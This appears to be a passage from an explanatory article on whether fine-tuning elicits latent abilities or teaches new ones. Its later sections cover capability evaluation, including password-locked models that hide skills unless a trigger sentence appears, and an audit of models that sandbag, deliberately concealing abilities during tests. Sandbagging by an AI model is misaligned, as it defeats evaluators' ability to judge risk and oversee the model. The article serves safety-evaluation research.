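| SmolLM3, GSM8K, best score | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

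None of the three models scored above 30 percent on GSM8K with an empty prompt. A 545-byte program, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. Raising it another 6 points required a program about 275 times as long.

The researchers' scripts take up at least 260 of the 545 bytes, so the program contains even less about mathematics than its size suggests. Most of the shortest programs in the study were prompts, so this one probably showed the model a few worked examples, and it can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. But an empty prompt is an unusually poor way to test a base model, so part of the jump may only reflect the model learning that it should solve the problem and stop.

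The shortest programs generally scored best when they used prompts, medium-length ones when they used training examples, and the longest when they used adapters. This makes sense, because a few examples in a prompt add almost no length, but adding more soon stops helping. An adapter can summarise a very large training set in a fixed length.

For comparison, the researchers also adapted versions of the models with random weights. The random Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1 percent on GSM8K, so the short programs depended on what the model had learned. On IFEval it reached 26.6 percent, presumably because even meaningless text can satisfy some of the rules.

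Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested the post-trained models and found that programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte, barely improved the scores. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 on IFEval. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, and that post-training makes it reachable with far less information.

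### Does SmolLM3 really need gigabytes?

The program that reaches SmolLM3's best GSM8K score takes up 6.2 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of the model (3 billion parameters at 16 bits each), because it stores a complete fine-tuned copy.

A program less than a thousandth as long should do the same job. The researchers made the fine-tuned copy by training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program could store this dataset, repeat the training with the same settings, and produce the same model, apart from small numerical differences. The result for Olmo 3 7B, which needed 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on the same test, is therefore a better guide to how much information a base model needs.

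Nobody can calculate the true task complexity, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Any working program gives an upper bound, but a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to find shorter programs by combining stored examples with a few trained parameters. They leave open whether their figures are close to the true minimum.

Other work suggests that much shorter programs can exist, at least for some models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning while changing only 13 numbers. These numbers control a fixed correction to the model's weights and take up 26 bytes. The model's score rose from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached 83 percent.

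Morris and colleagues suggest that training on examples makes the model learn many irrelevant details of wording, while a reward only indicates which attempts worked. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. Format may explain much of the GSM8K gain, since the untuned model scores 88.2 percent in another table of the same paper. The harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2.

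Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and replaced training with random guessing. They made 5,000 versions of a model by adding random noise to all its weights, tested each on a small training set, and had the best 50 vote on each answer. In most cases this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Voting gives the random method an advantage over models that get only one attempt, but on some tasks even a single random version did fairly well.

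A random number generator can recreate the noise from its starting number, called a seed. Choosing one of 5,000 seeds takes 13 bits, and choosing 50 takes at most 650. Any improvement in these versions must therefore come almost entirely from the original model. Small random changes were also more often useful in larger models, as we would expect if those models had learned more in pretraining. Gan and Isola found that part of the improvement came from better formatting and part from better reasoning.

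These results also answer part of Lambert's argument about computation. Morris and colleagues had to train on thousands of problems to find their 13 numbers, and Gan and Isola had to test thousands of models, but task complexity measures only the length of the final program. Developers might therefore use enormous amounts of computation in post-training and still make a change that takes few bits to describe, although nobody has shown this for the leading models.

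### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues argued that if a model already has an ability, a few examples should bring its score to the maximum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should always specify a target score, because gaining the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. A power law for fine-tuning is consistent with this, since each further gain takes more examples and therefore more bits.

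This is a reasonable way to resolve the disagreement, but it means giving up the claim that a few examples reach the best possible score. It also answers only part of Lambert's critique. Lambert objects to calling a change "superficial" when it makes a model reason at length, and a low bit count doesn't mean the effect on behaviour is small.

Chen and colleagues found that training only the output layer didn't produce all of the mathematics gain, but this doesn't show that the gain requires much new information. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 they studied, the output layer's 131 million numbers would take about 260 megabytes, well over a thousand times the space for LIMA's examples. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives.

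Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about a 2024 method that compresses the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K training data.

### Can a short program teach something new?

The definition makes the hypothesis easier to support than to refute. Finding one short program proves that a task is short given the model, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The researchers also found no principled way to decide which programs count as short and which scores count as high, so they report the whole trade-off and leave the judgement open. They could not measure how long the programs would have to be without a model, so that half of the claim is unmeasured, though it is very plausible that GSM8K would need a long program.

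A more basic problem is that a short program can contain new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues' 100 news events would fit in 100 sentences. At an assumed 30 tokens per sentence and 3 bits per token, these would take 9,000 bits, or about 1.1 kilobytes. A program containing them could make a model that can already write English answer questions about events after its pretraining. Under the definition, this task would count in favour of the hypothesis, even though the knowledge is new.

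The same applies to skills. LIMA's data compresses to 190 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with LLaMA, but the uncompressed text is about as long as *War and Peace*. At 2 bits per token, s1's 4.7 million tokens of worked solutions compress to about 1.2 megabytes. A person could learn a great deal from that much text, and perhaps a model could too. Bit counts in the tens or hundreds are strong evidence that a model already had an ability, but counts in the hundreds of thousands are much weaker evidence.

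Excess description length tries to separate the two cases by measuring how much useful information the model takes from its examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits needed to store the answer to example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the average for new examples after all the training. For $n$ examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}.$$

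Suppose each of 1,000 answers takes 300 bits to encode until the model learns the task, and 200 bits from then on. If the model learns the task after 20 examples, the total excess over 200 bits per answer is 2,000 bits. If it needs 800 examples, the total excess is 80,000 bits. If the answers are instead coin flips, each takes 1 bit both before and after training, so the total excess is zero, as it should be when there is nothing to learn. A program that stored the coin flips would still need a bit for each.

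Researchers can calculate this quantity from an ordinary training run, which they can't do for task complexity. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which its pattern depended on whether the model already had the relevant knowledge. But because it measures how well a model predicts the wording of answers, it also counts learning a teacher's style. The result also depends on the training method. The measure would be most useful for s1's or LIMO's examples, but nobody appears to have applied it to them.

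### Which models and which tasks?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tasks are easy by current standards and don't include AIME or any other test that requires long reasoning. The results therefore support the hypothesis for the kind of ability LIMA was about, but provide little evidence on whether fine-tuning on a thousand reasoning traces only brings out an ability in competition mathematics that the model already has.

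Another problem with the results for post-trained models is that both developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. If a model has already been trained on a task, another program can add little. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop in program length. They also ran the comparison on translation and a test of logical inference to help separate the effects.

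Even without this overlap, the drop wouldn't show that post-training only brought out existing abilities, because teaching the model a new skill would also shorten the programs. When the comparison uses the post-trained weights, the program length leaves out everything the model learned in post-training, including anything new. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of data. The finished model had also been trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in an intermediate stage, which the paper's own definitions place after pretraining.

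SmolLM3's higher scores are harder to explain as elicitation alone. The early version scored no higher than 58.4 percent on GSM8K with any program the researchers tried, including full fine-tuning on 395,000 examples, but the finished model reached 82.8 percent. Either the later training added something, or the early version had abilities that none of these methods brought out.

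## What do these findings mean for testing what a model can do?

Before releasing a model, developers and outside evaluators test whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. If the model has abilities that the testers' methods don't bring out, a low score may make it seem safer than it is. The error can be large. Fine-tuning Qwen on s1's thousand examples took 7 GPU hours and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent.

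### Why a score is a lower bound

Let $M$ be everything a particular user could do to a model, such as rewording the prompt, adding tools or fine-tuning it, and let $s(m)$ be the model's score after the change $m$. The best result within that user's reach is

$$C(M) = \max_{m \in M} s(m).$$

An evaluator who tries a few of these changes learns only that $C(M)$ is at least as high as the best result. Prompting alone therefore gives a lower bound, and fine-tuning often gives a higher one. The difference matters more when users can download the model's weights, because they can then train it on a thousand examples, which they can't do through a chat window.

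The argument applies to true scores, but measured scores can be too high. The model may have memorised the test problems. If an evaluator tries twenty methods on the 30 AIME problems and reports the best result, that result is also partly due to luck.

Before fine-tuning, a model with a latent ability can get the same score as a model that lacks the ability. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, whether the ability is latent or missing matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. Teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

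### Tests with a known hidden ability

Experiments on Qwen can't show how reliably fine-tuning finds hidden abilities, because nobody knows exactly what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem with their password-locked models, which had about 7 billion parameters and imitated a weaker model unless the prompt included a password. For most tasks, the weaker model had 1 billion parameters. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question.

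The researchers used the model's scores with the password as the target for fine-tuning. In mathematics and programming, where each demonstration is a complete worked answer, one demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability, and 512 did little better than 4. On MMLU, restoring most of it took a few hundred demonstrations. Each MMLU demonstration is only the letter of the right option, so it carries less information and is easier to memorise.

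Demonstrations from one area also restored abilities in others. After training on 512 solutions from one branch of mathematics, a model usually did as well on the other branches as if the solutions had come from all of them. The effect also carried over between mathematics and programming, but it was less consistent across the subjects in MMLU. Giving each area its own password made little difference, so an evaluator may not need examples of every task on which a model's abilities could be hidden.

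The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama but often stayed far below their own hidden level, no matter how many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's safety tests, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations by an earlier Claude to find out what it could do in areas such as cybersecurity.

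Training on correct demonstrations could also fail to recover a model's full ability. On a task that asked for the mistake in a faulty program, a locked model trained on reference explanations still fell far short. Training it instead on explanations by the strong model it had learned to imitate nearly closed the gap. As with s1.1, the results depended on who wrote the examples, and adding more examples did not make up the difference.

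Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to restore the abilities without good demonstrations, using only a check of whether each answer was right. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

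These models were probably easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability. The researchers first trained the strong behaviour and then locked it through fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about abilities that nobody hid on purpose, the kind that s1 and LIMO are supposed to have brought out.

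One demonstration, repeated for many epochs, was often enough to unlock a locked model, but the Qwen model that Sun and colleagues trained briefly on 100 reasoning traces got worse. If an evaluator sees no gain from a handful of demonstrations, a few hundred demonstrations or longer training might still work.

### When fine-tuning overstates an ability

A large gain after fine-tuning can lead testers to overestimate what a model could already do, because the model may have learned something new. An experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can happen. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed abilities during tests, unless they saw a password. Another team had to work out which two.

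Fine-tuning on one test question, with a correct answer written by a stronger model, fully restored both models' concealed abilities. But it also improved models that were concealing nothing. One of these gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the team wrongly concluded that it had been sandbagging. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama that the team used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

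Even when a model really was concealing an ability, the gain from training was a poor measure of how much it had concealed. On a set of cybersecurity exercises, one model scored 13 points higher with its password, but about 35 points higher after training on one demonstration. Some of the extra 22 points may have come from ordinary latent ability that the password didn't bring out, and some from what the demonstration taught. The team also trained for many epochs and kept whichever version scored highest on the test, which inflated the gains somewhat.

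The clearest case was tic-tac-toe, where one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. This required no hidden skill at tic-tac-toe, and the demonstration would presumably have helped much less against an opponent that varied its play.

Whether what a model learns from the fine-tuning examples counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The score after fine-tuning is the relevant one for judging what someone could do with the model's published weights, whether the examples taught the ability or brought it out. But that score may be far too high if the evaluator wants to know what the model could already do, or whether it was concealing something. In both cases, the test needs problems that the examples don't give away.

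An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by giving the same training to a model known not to be concealing anything. The ordinary Llama gained 10 points from one demonstration, so a similar gain in a suspect model was weak evidence of sandbagging. The evaluator can also train only a few parameters, since *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number needed might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. But needing many parameters wouldn't prove that the examples taught something new, because a latent ability might also take a larger change to bring out.

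### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

The s1 and LIMO experiments had three advantages that an evaluator of a leading model may lack: a stronger teacher, tasks with checkable answers, and a student that had not yet learned to reason at length.

The best model in a field has no stronger model to write its demonstrations. Demonstrations from weaker models tend to fall short, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with Llama's answers. Human-written ones may not work either, since Du and colleagues' human solutions barely worked even for an older Qwen model. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning models often develop their own style of reasoning, which training on another model's text could disrupt. A leading model might therefore do worse after fine-tuning on a thousand good examples even if it has the ability being tested.

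Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, but a person or program must judge the answers, and the model must sometimes produce a good one. Both conditions hold for competition mathematics. They are much harder to meet for open-ended work such as scientific research, where Taylor and colleagues doubt that evaluators could always write good example answers or judge answers reliably. Evaluators would then have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that the effect carries over to tasks they can't.

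The evidence on such transfer is mixed. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it worked well between mathematics and programming. Taylor and colleagues found that it worked for the model that concealed its abilities on many tasks, but hardly at all for the one that concealed them only on the cybersecurity exercises. Both studies used tasks that a program could grade, so neither measured transfer to open-ended work.

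The best evidence on whether heavily trained models have less left to unlock comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published the model's weights. They wanted to know how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it, so they mainly used the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

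In cybersecurity, this extra training barely helped. Scores on the hardest set of exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger internal model also brought no improvement, even when gpt-oss reworded those attempts in its own style. This fine-tuning was close to s1's method and had a stronger teacher and checkable answers, so the lack of either can't explain the failure.

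Wallace and colleagues think the model's earlier training explains this. Most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to carry out long tasks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also had extensive post-training before s1, but it still wrote short solutions. Whether the earlier training covered the ability in question probably matters more than how much training there was.

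By the pass@k measure, gpt-oss had a good deal of ability that it rarely showed and that fine-tuning did not make reliable. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the hardest exercises at least once if it had 367 tries at each. They acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have achieved more.

In biology, fine-tuning raised the scores substantially because the model stopped refusing and became more capable. Much of the improvement came from training it to use a web browser. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above the researchers' estimate of expert performance. Extensive post-training can therefore leave less ability to unlock in one area while hiding more in another, especially where developers have trained the model to refuse.

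### What do evaluators do about it?

Some evaluators recommended fine-tuning well before s1. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommended in its example guidelines at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working independently. The evaluator then looks at why the model still fails. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training data, a better tool or a bug fix would remove it on nearly any task. Examples include refusing a task and submitting an answer unchecked when there is plenty of time left. The evaluator fixes such failures or counts the attempt as a success.

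Other failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea, count as real if honest attempts to fix them don't work. The evaluator makes those attempts on a separate set of practice tasks, so that a high score doesn't come from training on the test. METR also suggests checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

This approach builds the lower-bound argument into the score, but it relies on someone correctly guessing which failures a little training would fix. METR described its categories as informed guesses that it had not tested, and the gpt-oss results give some reason to doubt them. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. Giving up too soon was one of gpt-oss's common mistakes, yet neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning raised its cybersecurity scores by much.

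The UK AI Security Institute puts more emphasis on methods that don't change a model's weights. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it lists better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another, but not fine-tuning. It justifies the effort by citing research in which such techniques improved models as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. The institute's researchers go further in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where they recommend that developers train models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging.

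The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, mentions fine-tuning by name. Under its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must minimise the risk of "under-elicitation", meaning that a test fails to bring out what a model can do. Their testers must also be at least as good at eliciting abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. Cheap fine-tuning makes that second requirement harder to meet, because even an attacker with a small budget can use a suitable set of a thousand traces if it is already public, as s1's is.

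OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for a similar reason. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways malicious users could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. The company concluded that even its adversarially trained versions stayed below its threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity, and this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

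Such testing was not yet the norm among developers in 2025. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so. The gpt-oss tests are a clear example, but anyone would soon be able to change that model's weights. The case for fine-tuning is less obvious for a model that stays on its developer's servers, although METR points out that someone could steal the weights and users may find prompts and tools that the testers missed.

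These organisations cite misuse, theft, sandbagging and the general benefits of elicitation as their reasons, rather than the results of LIMA, s1 or LIMO. METR comes closest with its category of failures that a little training data would fix, but its guidelines predate s1 and LIMO by almost a year.
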